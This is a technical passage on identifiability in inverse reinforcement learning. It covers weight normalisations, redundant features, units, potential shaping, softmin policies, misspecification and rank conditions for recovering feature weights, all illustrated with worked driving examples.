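Papers often adopt the simplex without discussing signs. Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, add it to remove the free scale and to avoid the zero solution. They give the linear quadratic regulator as an example of a weighted sum of features, with the entries of the cost matrices as weights. These entries can be negative. A cost that penalises the gap between two positions is

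(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂²,

which has a weight of −2 on the product x₁x₂. Non-negative weights rule out this ordinary cost unless the engineer thought to list −x₁x₂ as the feature.

Absorbing a sign can also make the computation harder. Ahmadi and colleagues use the simplex when their features are non-linear because a sum of convex (bowl-shaped) functions with non-negative weights is itself convex, which makes the expert's problem tractable. If φ is convex, M − φ is concave (dome-shaped), so moving the sign into the feature doesn't make the cost convex. Singh and colleagues infer the cost from equations that any optimal choice must satisfy. If the cost is convex, any choice that satisfies the equations is optimal, but for other costs it may not be.

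In many applications the signs of the weights are obvious. Almost all drivers want to avoid collisions, for example. Syed and Schapire built an algorithm in 2007 that uses known signs. The signs are harder to determine for features such as speed, which some drivers like and others dislike.

### One cost, several sets of weights

An engineer who doesn't know the sign of speed might include both speed and slowness as features and learn their weights from the data. Every cost then has a version on the simplex, but it has more than one. With weights in the order closeness, slowness, speed, the driver's weights (0.75, 0.25, 0) give the costs above. The weights (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) give A, B and C costs of 0.5625, 0.45 and 0.3875. The differences between the options are exactly half as large, so an exact minimiser makes the same choice from any menu with either set of weights.

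Many more sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Speed and slowness always add up to 1, so adding a number t to both of their weights adds t to the cost of every option. Dividing by the new total, 1 + 2t, makes the weights sum to one again. As t grows, the weight on closeness falls from 0.75 towards zero, although the driver's behaviour never changes. An observer who read the weight on closeness as the driver's concern for safety could get any positive value up to 0.75.

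Indicator features, which are 1 when something is true and 0 otherwise, cause the same problem. Suppose a motorway has three lanes, and each lane has a feature that is 1 when the car is in it. Exactly one feature is 1, so the features always sum to one. The weights (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) and (0, 1/3, 2/3) both lie on the simplex. Subtracting 1/6 from each weight in the first set and doubling the results gives the second set, so the two sets give the same cost, shifted and rescaled.

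*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constrains a table of rewards, one for each pair of state and action, to the simplex. This is the lane example with an indicator for every pair. The constraint removes the ambiguity of scale, as the paper intends, but an observer can still shift all the rewards by a constant and then rescale them to sum to one. The constraint also allows the trivial reward of 1/N for each of the N pairs, which makes every policy optimal.

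A short calculation shows when this kind of duplication is possible. Two weight vectors c and c′ give versions of the same cost if, for some λ > 0 and some constant a,

c′·φ(x,u) = λ c·φ(x,u) + a

for every state and action. Rearranging gives (c′ − λc)·φ(x,u) = a. Suppose no weighted sum of the features is constant except the one with all weights zero. Then c′ = λc, and since both sets of weights sum to one, λ = 1. Each cost then has at most one set of weights on the simplex. Speed and slowness fail this condition, as do the three lane indicators.

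Removing one feature from the redundant group solves the problem, but it again raises the question of whether the weights are non-negative. If the engineer drops the indicator for the left lane, the weights on the other two measure how much worse those lanes are than the left one. These weights are non-negative only if the left lane has the lowest cost, and the engineer may not know whether it does.

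In *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach*, Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) infer the costs behind recorded human arm movements, using positive weights that sum to one. The last weight is then one minus the sum of the others, which leaves one fewer unknown. They rule out redundant features by assuming that the rank of the matrix of feature and constraint gradients along the trajectory falls short of its number of columns by at most one. This leaves only one direction for the weights. Including both speed and slowness as features would violate the assumption, because their gradients are exact opposites and cancel out.

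### Changing the units

Suppose a driver's cost depends on the distance from the centre of the lane in metres and on delay in seconds, with a weight of 0.5 on each. If the engineer switches to decimetres, every distance becomes ten times as large, so its weight must fall to 0.05 to keep the cost the same. Dividing both weights by their sum, 0.55, gives about 0.09 for distance and 0.91 for delay. The driver behaves as before, but a reader who takes the weights as percentages of importance would conclude that delay has risen from 50% to about 91%.

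The weights still depend on the choice of scale when every feature runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a speed of 1 in the running example means 130 km/h. If the scale ran up to 260 km/h, every speed value would halve and the driver's weight on speed would have to double to −2. After the switch to slowness, the normalised weights would be 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.75 and 0.25. An engineer who sets the scale by the fastest car in the data will get different weights for the same driver from different recordings.

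The ratio of two weights gives the rate at which one feature trades off against the other, so it can be interpreted only if the features' units are stated. With distance in metres, weights of 0.5 on delay and 0.5 on distance off centre mean that one second of delay is as bad as being one metre off centre. With distance in decimetres, the same trade-off gives weights of about 0.91 and 0.09, since one second is then as bad as ten decimetres.

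Redundant features also make this reading wrong, unless the observer first combines them. With weights of (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) on closeness, slowness and speed, the weight on speed cancels part of the weight on slowness and leaves 0.125. The ratio of closeness to slowness is therefore 3 to 1, as it was originally, even though their listed weights are equal. For the lane indicators, the ratios of differences between weights stay the same. Under both sets of weights, moving from the left lane to the middle raises the cost by as much as moving from the middle to the right.

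### What other normalisations exclude

*On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization* (2017) points out that the solutions of the inverse problem form a convex cone. If a cost explains the expert's behaviour, so does any positive multiple of it, and so does the sum of any two such costs. A normalisation keeps only the costs on a slice through this cone. Some costs have no positive multiple on the slice, so the normalisation excludes them entirely.

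| Rule | Running example | Excludes, besides the zero cost |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights that sum to one | Closeness 0.75, slowness 0.25 | Weights with an unexpected sign |
| Weights of unit length | Closeness 0.95, speed −0.32 | Nothing |
| Closeness weight fixed at 1 | Closeness 1, speed −0.33 | Costs with a zero or negative weight on closeness |
| Weights that sum to one, with any signs | Closeness 1.5, speed −0.5 | Weights with a zero or negative total |
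| Lowest cost 0 and highest cost 1 | A, B and C cost 1, 0.36 and 0 | Constant costs |
| Excess costs that sum to one | A, B and C exceed the best option by 0.74, 0.26 and 0 | Constant costs |

Ahmadi and colleagues require the weights of a linear cost to have unit length, meaning that their squares sum to one, because this rule requires no knowledge of the weights' signs. In their example with the choice (0, 0), it keeps every direction from (1, 0) to (1, −1), so the observer can see how little the choice has revealed. However, the rule suits standard optimisation methods less well than the simplex, which is flat and convex. Vectors of unit length form the surface of a sphere, which is not convex because the point halfway between two of them lies inside the sphere.

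*Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes that one weight is known, which fixes the scale and rules out the zero solution. The paper calls this assumption "without loss of generality" because rescaling the cost doesn't change the optimal behaviour. This holds if the chosen weight is not zero and its sign is known. In linear quadratic control, the weight on the square of a control input often meets this condition, because the standard theory requires it to be positive. In the running example, fixing the weight on speed at 1 would rule out a driver who likes to go fast. When the chosen weight is valid, the other weights can be read directly as rates of exchange. If the weight on closeness is fixed at 1, a weight of −0.33 on speed means that the driver would accept an increase in closeness of 0.33 to go faster by 1.

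Fixing one weight and fixing the sum of the weights are both linear constraints. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (2024) imposes a general linear constraint on a problem whose solutions form a line through the origin. Unless the line is parallel to the constraint, the constraint picks out one point on it, which the observer can find by solving a system of linear equations. Requiring the weights to sum to one excludes a driver with weights of 1 on closeness and −1 on speed, because every multiple of these weights sums to zero.

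Amin and Singh avoid most of these problems by normalising the reward values instead of the weights. Their rule sets the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, and it works the same way for costs. The driver's original costs of 1.5, 0.6 and 0.1 become 1, 0.36 and 0, as do the costs from the weights (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). A change of units has no effect because each option's cost stays the same, and the rule doesn't require knowing the weights' signs.

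This canonical form also provides a sensible measure of error. Amin and Singh count a reward as approximately identified if its canonical form differs from the true reward's by at most ε in every state. But the observer has to find the lowest and highest costs over all states, which can be difficult in a large problem. The canonical costs also depend on which states are included. Adding the empty lane, which costs −0.7 under the driver's true weights, changes the canonical costs of A, B and C to 1, 0.59 and 0.36.

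Amin and Singh call the ambiguity that these rules address representational, because it concerns only how to write down a given set of preferences. Choosing a canonical form cannot reduce the other kind of ambiguity, which remains when an experiment provides too little information to distinguish one set of preferences from another. For example, even if the weights on closeness and slowness must be non-negative and sum to one, the driver's single choice of C is consistent with any closeness weight from 0.57 to 1.

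Amin and Singh treat constant rewards as a special case, because an agent with a constant reward may behave exactly like one that wants something specific. An algorithm that always recognised a constant reward would therefore have to misidentify some agents whose rewards are not constant. They require an algorithm to succeed only if the true reward is not constant, and let it return anything otherwise. A normalisation that excludes constant costs likewise assumes that the expert cares about something.

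For continuous states and actions, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, exclude constant costs with an integral. The obvious constraint would be that the cost C(x,u) integrates to 1 over all states and actions. But a constant cost can satisfy that, just as a reward of 1/N satisfies the simplex constraint for a table. They therefore integrate the quantity

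C(x,u) + γE[V(x′)] − V(x),

where V(x) is the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards and x′ is the next state. This is the excess cost of taking action u now and behaving optimally afterwards, compared with behaving optimally from the start. It is zero for optimal actions and positive for the rest.

The integral constraint excludes every constant cost, because all actions are then optimal and the excess cost is zero everywhere, so it cannot integrate to 1. The constraint fixes the scale of C but still allows a constant to be added. For example, adding 5 to C raises V by 5/(1 − γ) in every state, and the changes cancel in the excess cost. Kamoutsi and colleagues describe the proof as a minor extension of an earlier result for deterministic control in continuous time. In that setting, *Linear conic optimization for inverse optimal control* (2014) also uses a normalisation to exclude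 trivial costs.

In one proof in the same paper, Kamoutsi and colleagues assume "without loss of generality" that the true cost is a weighted sum of known features, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In the optimisation problem they then solve, the weights may have either sign, and only the sum of their absolute values has an upper limit. This looser constraint is probably better for an observer who does not know the signs in advance.

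### Looking for a short list of features

Engineers often start with many candidate features and would like most of the weights to be zero. The standard tool is an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights to the fitting error:

κ(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₖ|), with κ > 0.

If the weights are not restricted to the simplex, the fitting procedure can lower this penalty by shrinking them, and some reach zero. On the simplex, the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so their absolute values also sum to one. The penalty therefore equals κ for every candidate and does not affect which one the procedure chooses.

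Li, Rangapuram and Slawski (2016), in *Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints*, show that no other convex penalty can favour sparse weights there either. The reason is easiest to see for a penalty that treats all features alike. The k sparsest weight vectors each put a weight of 1 on a single feature, so they all have the same penalty. Their average is the vector with equal weights on all k features. A convex function's value at the average of several points is at most the average of its values at those points, so the penalty for equal weights is no greater than the penalty for the sparsest vectors.

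An alternative penalty is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 1 for the weights (1, 0), 1.6 for (0.75, 0.25) and 2 for (0.5, 0.5), so it is a rough count of the features in use. It is harder to minimise because it is not convex. Li and colleagues also recommend a simpler method, fitting the weights on the simplex without a penalty and then setting the small ones to zero. Another shortcut is to drop the requirement that the weights sum to one, apply the L1 penalty, and divide by the total at the end. In their experiments this had a considerably larger error than the unpenalised fit. They tested the methods on problems such as choosing an investment portfolio and reconstructing signals, so the size of the difference may not carry over to inverse reinforcement learning.

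The result of setting small weights to zero also depends on the units. With a cut-off of 0.1, an engineer who measures the distance from the lane's centre in metres gets weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and keeps both features. For the same driver, an engineer who measures it in decimetres gets a weight of 0.09 for the distance and discards it. Qu and colleagues instead compare whole sets of features and penalise each set according to the largest values its features take in the data. Their penalty also depends on the units, since the distance feature contributes ten times as much to it in decimetres as in metres.

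## What else can change in the cost when decisions unfold over time?

A driver who overtakes a lorry may enjoy overtaking, or may dislike it and do it anyway to reach the clear road ahead. When one decision leads to another, an observer has to work out how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate cost and how much from the costs that follow. Different splits can fit the same behaviour, and the observer can't tell which is right just by fixing the level and scale of the cost.

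Suppose staying behind a lorry costs 1 per step, while overtaking costs 5 and puts the driver on a clear road, where cruising costs 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying behind forever costs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and overtaking at once costs 5, so an exact minimiser overtakes.

Now suppose that staying costs 0.4, overtaking −1 and cruising 0. Staying forever costs 4 and overtaking at once costs −1, so the driver still overtakes, and doing so still lowers the total cost by 5. But this driver likes overtaking, which has gone from the highest cost of the three actions to the lowest. A shift and a positive rescaling could not have produced that change, because they preserve the order of the costs.

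### Potential shaping

Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. It uses a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. A step from state x to state x′ gets the new cost

C′(x,u,x′) = C(x,u) + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x).

In the example, the potential is 6 behind the lorry and 0 on the clear road. Staying now costs 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 6 = 0.4, and overtaking costs 5 + 0 − 6 = −1.

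To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the discounted changes along any sequence of states:

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + [γ²Φ(x₂) − γΦ(x₁)] + [γ³Φ(x₃) − γ²Φ(x₂)] + …

The sum telescopes, meaning the positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀) remains. If the discount factor is below 1 and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(x_T) approaches zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the total by −Φ(x₀), which depends on where the driver starts but not on what the driver does. Both totals in the example fell by 6, from 10 to 4 and from 5 to −1.

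Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 for the forward problem, where designers want to guide a learning algorithm with extra rewards without changing what it finally learns to do. Their result holds for any transition probabilities.

Adding a constant a to every cost is a special case of shaping in which the potential has the same value k in every state. This potential changes the cost of each step by γk − k = −(1 − γ)k, so k = −a/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, adding 2 per step corresponds to a potential of −20 everywhere.

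This no longer works without discounting, because a constant potential then changes nothing. In the earlier route-choice example, adding 1 to the cost of every segment changed the driver's route. Undiscounted shaping would have changed both routes' totals by the same amount, Φ(destination) − Φ(start). With discounting, or with several possible destinations, shaping still doesn't change which route is best if the potential is zero wherever a trip can end.

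### What a softmin policy determines

For a softmin driver, whose choice probabilities carry more information than a single best action, one might hope to recover the potential too. The sequential version of the model first adds the expected future cost to the immediate one:

Q(x,u) = C(x,u) + γE[V(x′)].

The driver then applies the softmin formula to Q, which gives

π(u|x) = exp(−β[Q(x,u) − V(x)]),

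V(x) = −(1/β) ln Σᵤ exp(−βQ(x,u)).

V(x) is the soft value of state x, a smoothed version of the lowest cost from there onwards. The definitions of Q and V together form the soft Bellman equation. Taking logarithms of the policy and rearranging gives

C(x,u) = −(1/β) ln π(u|x) + V(x) − γE[V(x′)].

With a long enough record, the observer can estimate the policy and the transition probabilities by counting. If β and γ are also known, V is the only unknown on the right-hand side. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the observer can replace V with any function v of the state, and the resulting cost will produce exactly the observed policy.

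The proof substitutes this cost back into the model. For each action,

exp(−β[C(x,u) + γE[v(x′)]]) = π(u|x) exp(−βv(x)).

The probabilities sum to one, so summing the terms over the actions gives exp(−βv(x)). Therefore v satisfies the soft Bellman equation, and dividing each term by the sum gives back π. The equation has no other solution. If another solution differed from v by g(x), then g in every state would lie between the smallest and largest values of γg. The largest value of g would be at most γ times itself, so it could not be positive. Similarly, the smallest could not be negative, so g is zero everywhere.

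Any two costs that explain the same softmin policy therefore differ only by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 costs, but the four probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy provides only 300 independent numbers. The remaining 100 unknowns are the values of the potential, one for each state.

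Economists had this theorem about two decades earlier. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice models, the economists' version of the softmin agent.

### Why exact optimisation gives the observer less

With β = 1, a softmin driver with the original costs stays behind the lorry 56% of the time at each step and overtakes 44%. Staying is more common even though overtaking is cheaper in total, because the model includes a bonus for randomness and the driver has no choices to make on the clear road. If cruising costs 0, these frequencies imply that ten times the cost of staying, minus the cost of overtaking, is 5. This is true if staying costs 1 and overtaking costs 5, but also if staying costs 0.4 and overtaking costs −1.

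A driver who minimises cost exactly overtakes, so the observer can conclude only that overtaking costs at most ten times as much as staying. This inequality holds if staying costs 1 and overtaking costs 5, but it also holds if overtaking costs 9, in which case the driver saves 1 instead of 5.

Cao and colleagues also claim that any reward that is positive for the expert's action in each state, and zero for every other action, explains an exactly optimal policy. That seems too broad, because an agent might do better by giving up a small reward now to reach a state with a much larger one, in which case the observed policy would not be optimal.

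*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes every reward that fits such a policy. In terms of cost, the observer picks any function ψ(x) as the lowest total cost from state x, then chooses C so that C(x,u) + γE[ψ(x′)] equals ψ(x) for the optimal actions and exceeds it for all others. The size of the excess is arbitrary, so two costs can have the same best policy but rank the others very differently.

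Even this description assumes that the observer sees every optimal action. If an expert has two equally good actions but always takes the same one, the observer cannot tell that the other is just as good.

### Which changes matter for imitation and for transfer

Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. This allows another invisible change, called S′-redistribution, which alters the costs of particular outcomes but keeps the average cost of each action the same. If overtaking leads to a clear road half the time and to roadworks the other half, raising the cost of one outcome by 3 and lowering the cost of the other by 3 doesn't change the driver's choice. An outcome with probability zero can have any cost.

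The table sets out what each change does in an endless discounted problem when the expert's β stays fixed.

| Change to the cost | Softmin policy | Optimal policy | Optimal policy under new transition probabilities | Optimal policy under a new discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Positive rescaling | Can change | Same | Same | Same |
| Potential shaping | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
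| S′-redistribution | Same | Same | Can change | Same |
| Any change that keeps the same optimal actions | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change |

This ambiguity does no harm when the goal is to imitate the expert in the original environment. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive rescaling. A softmin policy determines the reward up to the first two, so an observer with the right model can rank every policy in that environment correctly. An exactly optimal policy is enough for copying the expert, but it generally doesn't determine the full ranking, except in trivial cases such as a single state with two actions.

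Learned costs are harder to transfer to a new situation. Suppose the driver meets a long convoy, where overtaking one lorry only puts the driver behind the next. With the true costs of 1 and 5, the driver should stay behind the first lorry, but an observer who had learned costs of 0.4 and −1 would predict that the driver keeps overtaking.

This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's result, which covers all transition probabilities, because their shaping term depends on the state the driver actually reaches. An overtaking move that ends behind another lorry would have a shaped cost of 5 + 0.9 × 6 − 6 = 4.4, compared with 0.4 for staying, and the observer would correctly predict that the driver stays. The figure of −1 applies only to overtaking moves that end on a clear road. Since no other kind occurred on the original road, the observer could not learn from the data that the cost should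 be 4.4 in a convoy.

### Assuming the wrong environment or the wrong expert

An observer may also be wrong about the original environment. Skalse and Abate measure the error in a learned reward with a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and can be at most 1. They show that if the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no method based on the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

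In the example, a small error in the discount factor can reverse the driver's choice. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but the driver's is really 0.91. A potential of 100 behind the lorry changes the cost of staying from 1 to −9 and the cost of overtaking from 5 to −95. At 0.9, staying forever totals −90 and overtaking totals −95, so overtaking still has the lower total and the observer regards the new costs as equivalent to the originals. At 0.91, staying totals −100 and overtaking −95, so a driver with the new costs would stay, while one with the original costs would still overtake. With a larger potential, an even smaller error would reverse the choice.

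Transition probabilities cause a similar problem. If the observer believes that overtaking always leads to a clear road, a cost of 1,000 for ending up behind another lorry fits the data as well as any other. If that happened once in a hundred attempts, it would add about 10 to the expected cost of overtaking, enough to give staying the lower expected cost.

The result for transition probabilities requires a model of choice whose predictions don't change under S′-redistribution. The result for the discount factor requires a model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, and an environment with at least one state where the action affects the next state. The exact minimiser and the usual softmin models meet both requirements on the model. The theorems allow any reward function and concern the worst case, so they don't imply that a typical error will be large. An observer who limits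 the size of the costs, or builds them from a short list of features, may exclude pairs like −9 and −95.

Still, the discount factor is hard to get right. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) treats it as known because estimating it from choices requires further assumptions or data. Skalse and Abate also cite extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, a pattern that no single discount factor can reproduce.

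If the observer assumes the wrong β but the rest of the softmin model is right, the learned reward is only rescaled. Confusing two kinds of softmin agent is a more serious mistake. The driver in the example allows for the randomness of its own later choices, whereas a Boltzmann-rational driver applies the softmin formula to the total cost of each action followed by optimal behaviour. With the same costs, the Boltzmann-rational driver would overtake 62% of the time instead of 44%. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality and saw a rate of 44% would wrongly conclude that staying had the lower cost.

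Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies for any expert who has some chance of taking every action and takes the optimal ones most often. Under their definition, the assumption that the expert is exactly optimal tolerates no misspecification.

A small error in the estimated policy can also reverse the learned preference, because an expert who barely prefers overtaking and one who barely prefers staying both choose each action about half the time. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of choice avoids this problem, but their proof relies on experts who are almost indifferent to everything. They consider such experts unlikely and suggest excluding very small rewards.

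### Choosing one cost from the many that fit

The simplest representative has v equal to zero in every state. With β = 1, the cost of an action is then −ln π(u|x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. In the example, staying costs 0.58, overtaking 0.82 and cruising 0. An agent that had these costs and considered only the present step would behave just like the driver.

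Van der Laan and colleagues show that the log-policy is enough to compare policies. Under the log-policy costs, staying forever costs 5.82 and overtaking at once costs 0.82. The difference is 5, as it is under the true costs, although the observer has used nothing but the driver's choice frequencies. Shaping adds the same amount to the total cost of every policy, so the amount cancels when one total is subtracted from another. (The comparison is in units that fix β at 1.)

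The same reasoning applies to some changes in the available choices. If a hospital withdrew one treatment, every cost consistent with a doctor's past decisions would give the same prediction of what the doctor would prescribe instead. This holds only if the discount factor and the effects of the remaining treatments stay the same.

The observer generally has to assume a particular potential to predict behaviour under new transition probabilities. Each row of the following table uses a different assumption. All five sets of costs reproduce the driver's behaviour on the original road and give the same saving of 5 from overtaking, but they lead to very different predictions for the convoy.

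| Assumption | Staying | Overtaking | Cruising | Predicted rate of overtaking in the convoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true costs) | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2% |
| Every state has the same soft value (log-policy) | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0 | 44% |
| Staying and cruising cost 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 99% |
| The available actions' costs average 0 in each state | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 71% |
| The cost depends only on the state | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 50% |

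The log-policy is a poor guide here because under it the driver is no worse off behind a lorry than on a clear road, and so has no reason to overtake less often when the clear road disappears.

Economists usually fix the cost of one action in every state, known as the anchor. Kang explains how this determines everything else. For the anchor, the soft Bellman equation becomes

V(x) = C(x,anchor) + γE[V(x′)] + (1/β) ln π(anchor|x),

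where V is the only unknown. If staying costs 0, the value behind the lorry must satisfy V = 0.9V + ln 0.56, so V is about −5.8. The cost of overtaking is then −5.8 − ln 0.44, or about −5.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit the behaviour the model can represent. That is right for the original road, but in the convoy a wrong anchor leads to a prediction of 99% when the true figure is 2%. If the observer had fixed overtaking at 5 and cruising at 0, the same calculation would have returned the true cost of staying. An anchor is safest when its cost comes from outside the choice data. Kang's example is a bus operator deciding when to replace an engine, where the analyst supplies the price of a new one.

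Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor by fixing the average cost, in each state, of the actions a reference policy would take. If that policy always takes the anchor, this is the usual rule. If it picks actions at random, the costs in each state must average zero. No state can then be worse than another on average, so the cost cannot represent a driver who finds every option behind a lorry unpleasant. The observer can also fix the total cost of following the reference policy from each state. If a separate dataset records the costs of actions taken under the reference policy, the observer can estimate the averages from it instead of assuming them.

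Machine-learning researchers have often assumed instead that the cost depends only on the state. In the example, this wrongly gives overtaking no higher a cost than staying behind the lorry. When the assumption is true, it can determine the cost up to a constant, but only if the actions lead to sufficiently varied states. Kang examines adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a 2017 method that trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. The split is unique if the reward depends only on the state, each action has only one possible outcome, training reaches its exact optimum and the states are connected. States are connected if every state can be reached by some step, and any two states are linked by a chain in which each neighbouring pair can be reached in one step from the same state. If outcomes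 are random, the transitions must also be varied enough that only a constant potential has the same expected next value under every action.

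## When do demonstrations determine the feature weights?

Assuming that the cost function is a weighted sum of a short list of features rules out most of the cost functions that could otherwise explain a driver's behaviour. Whether only one set of weights remains depends on how the driver chooses, which features are on the list, and in which situations the observer has watched the driver.

### Exact choices leave a range of weights

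Return to closeness and slowness, and call their weights w and 1 − w. If the driver is an exact minimiser, choosing C (closeness 0.1, slowness 0.8) over B (0.4, 0.4) means that

0.1w + 0.8(1 − w) ≤ 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w),

which simplifies to w ≥ 4/7, or about 0.57. Choosing C over A implies only that w is at least 0.5, which adds nothing. Now suppose the observer sees the same driver choose from two more menus.

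| Options (closeness, slowness) | Choice | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.8, 0.1), B (0.4, 0.4), C (0.1, 0.8) | C | w ≥ 4/7 |
| D (0.5, 0.1), E (0.2, 0.7) | E | w ≥ 2/3 |
| F (0.3, 0.2), G (0.2, 0.6) | F | w ≤ 0.8 |

Together, the choices put w between 0.67 and 0.8. The true value is 0.75, but the choices give no reason to prefer it to any other value in the interval. The normalisation has removed the scale of the cost, so the remaining uncertainty is about the driver's preferences. Closeness is twice as bad as slowness at w = 0.67 and four times as bad at w = 0.8.

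Showing the driver the same menus again doesn't help, because an exact minimiser with no ties makes the same choices every time. A new menu helps only if different weights in the interval lead to different choices. Every weight in the interval leads the driver to prefer (0.1, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.1), so that choice adds no information. A choice between (0.1, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.1) splits the interval at 5/7. The driver takes the first option, which raises the lower limit to about 0.71. An observer who could design each menu to halve the interval would need eight choices to narrow the original interval to a width of less than 0.001, but would never reduce it to a single value.

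In a sequential problem, the inequalities compare feature expectations, μ. If the expert's policy is optimal, then c·μ(expert) ≤ c·μ(π) for every other policy π. Each inequality cuts the simplex along a flat boundary, so the weights that satisfy all of them usually form a region with flat sides.

### Continuous actions and the recovery matrix

A demonstrator that minimises its cost exactly reveals more about the feature weights if it can adjust its action by any amount. At the best action, no small change in either direction lowers the cost, so the derivative of the cost is zero. This gives the observer an equation in the weights instead of an inequality.

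*Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) uses such equations to find the weights when the dynamics are deterministic and the observer has seen only part of a trajectory. To illustrate the method, suppose a driver is correcting the car's position in its lane. Let xₖ be the distance from the centre after step k, in decimetres, and uₖ the sideways movement during that step, so that xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + uₖ. The cost of each step is c₁xₖ² + c₂uₖ².

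The equations also contain a costate λₖ, which is the amount by which the total cost from step k onwards would rise for each extra decimetre off centre at step k. On an optimal trajectory,

2c₂uₖ + λₖ = 0,

λₖ = 2c₁xₖ + λₖ₊₁.

The first equation balances the cost of a slightly different movement against its effect on later position costs. The second splits the effect of being off centre into immediate and later costs.

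Suppose the observer sees the driver move from 8 to 4 and then to 2. The movements are −4 and −2. Eliminating λ₁ and λ₂ leaves

12c₁ − 8c₂ + λ₃ = 0,

4c₁ − 4c₂ + λ₃ = 0.

Subtracting one from the other gives 8c₁ = 4c₂, so the weight on movement is twice the weight on position. The normalised weights are 1/3 for position and 2/3 for movement.

Jin and colleagues call the table of coefficients in these equations the recovery matrix. Here its rows are (12, −8, 1) and (4, −4, 1). In general, the unknowns are the r weights and the n costates at the end of the observed stretch, one for each state variable. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent equations. The true weights and costates solve all the equations, and so does any multiple of them, so the rank can be at most r + n − 1. If the rank reaches this limit, every solution is a multiple of the true one, and the weights are unique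 up to scale. In the example, r = 2 and n = 1, so two independent equations are enough. After only one step, there would be a single equation, and any pair of weights would satisfy it for some value of the costate.

The final costate represents everything that happens after the observations end. If the observer wrongly set λ₃ to zero, the first equation would imply a weight ratio of 2 to 3 and the second would imply equal weights. Earlier methods that assumed a complete trajectory set the final costate to zero even when given only part of one. In a simulated linear system with weights of 0.507, 0.845 and 0.169, these methods converged to 0.018, −0.382 and 0.924 when the observations began late. The method of Jin and colleagues found the correct weights after about 20 steps, wherever the observations began.

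The scale factor can still be negative, because derivatives are also zero at a maximum. Jin and colleagues require the weights to sum to one, which selects the correct sign if the true weights have a positive sum.

A rank below r + n − 1 can have two causes. First, the demonstration may be uninformative. For example, if a driver is already at the centre and stays there, position and movement are both zero, so the weights drop out of the equations. A longer or more varied demonstration may fix this. Second, two different sets of weights may explain the whole trajectory, perhaps because the engineer listed redundant features. In that case, observing more of the trajectory cannot raise the rank to r + n − 1. A rank of r + n means that no non-zero weights satisfy the equations, so the list is probably missing a feature.

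Engineers tend to add extra features to avoid missing a relevant one. Jin and colleagues show that a superfluous feature does no harm when the rank condition holds, because it receives a weight of zero. But each added feature increases the chance that another combination of features explains the same trajectory.

### Testing the features of a softmin expert

A softmin expert's choice frequencies also give equations for the cost, but a single policy determines the cost only up to potential shaping, even if the observer knows β, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. With a fixed list of features, two sets of weights therefore predict the same policy only if their costs differ by a shaping term.

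Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) give a test for this in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The cost is unique if no nonzero shaping term is a weighted sum of the features. For the weights to be unique too, the features must be linearly independent, meaning that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. To check the condition on shaping, the observer can write the features and the shaping terms as columns with one entry for each state and action. The rank of all the columns together must equal the rank of the features plus the rank of the shaping terms.

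Suppose a road has two lanes, and at each step the driver can stay in the current lane or switch. The discount factor is 0.9. A potential with value p in the left lane and q in the right lane changes the costs as follows:

| Lane | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.1p | 0.9q − p |
| Right | −0.1q | 0.9p − q |

If the features are an indicator for each lane, any weighted sum of them gives staying and switching the same cost within a lane. A shaping term has this form only if p = q, and then it adds −0.1p to all four costs. The two indicators always sum to one, so weighting each by −0.1p produces the same constant, and the features fail the test. For example, at β = 1 the weights (3, 1) and (2, 0) predict the same behaviour.

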